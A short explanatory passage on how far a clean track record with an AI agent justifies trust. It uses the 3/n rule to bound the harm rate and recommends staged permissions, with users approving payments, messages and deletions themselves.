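A user's own clean record with an agent provides limited assurance. After 100 sessions without a harmful action, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3% per session on the rate of harmful actions. At that rate, the next 100 sessions would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The record may also come from a model that the company has since replaced. The user therefore needs other grounds for confidence, such as someone else's tests of the agent.

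Permissions also differ in how much harm a mistake would do. A hundred sessions of editing files in a test folder provide little evidence about how the agent would handle a company's customer database. Users can apply staged exposure by first letting the agent act freely on work they can restore from a backup, while still approving payments, messages and permanent deletions themselves.
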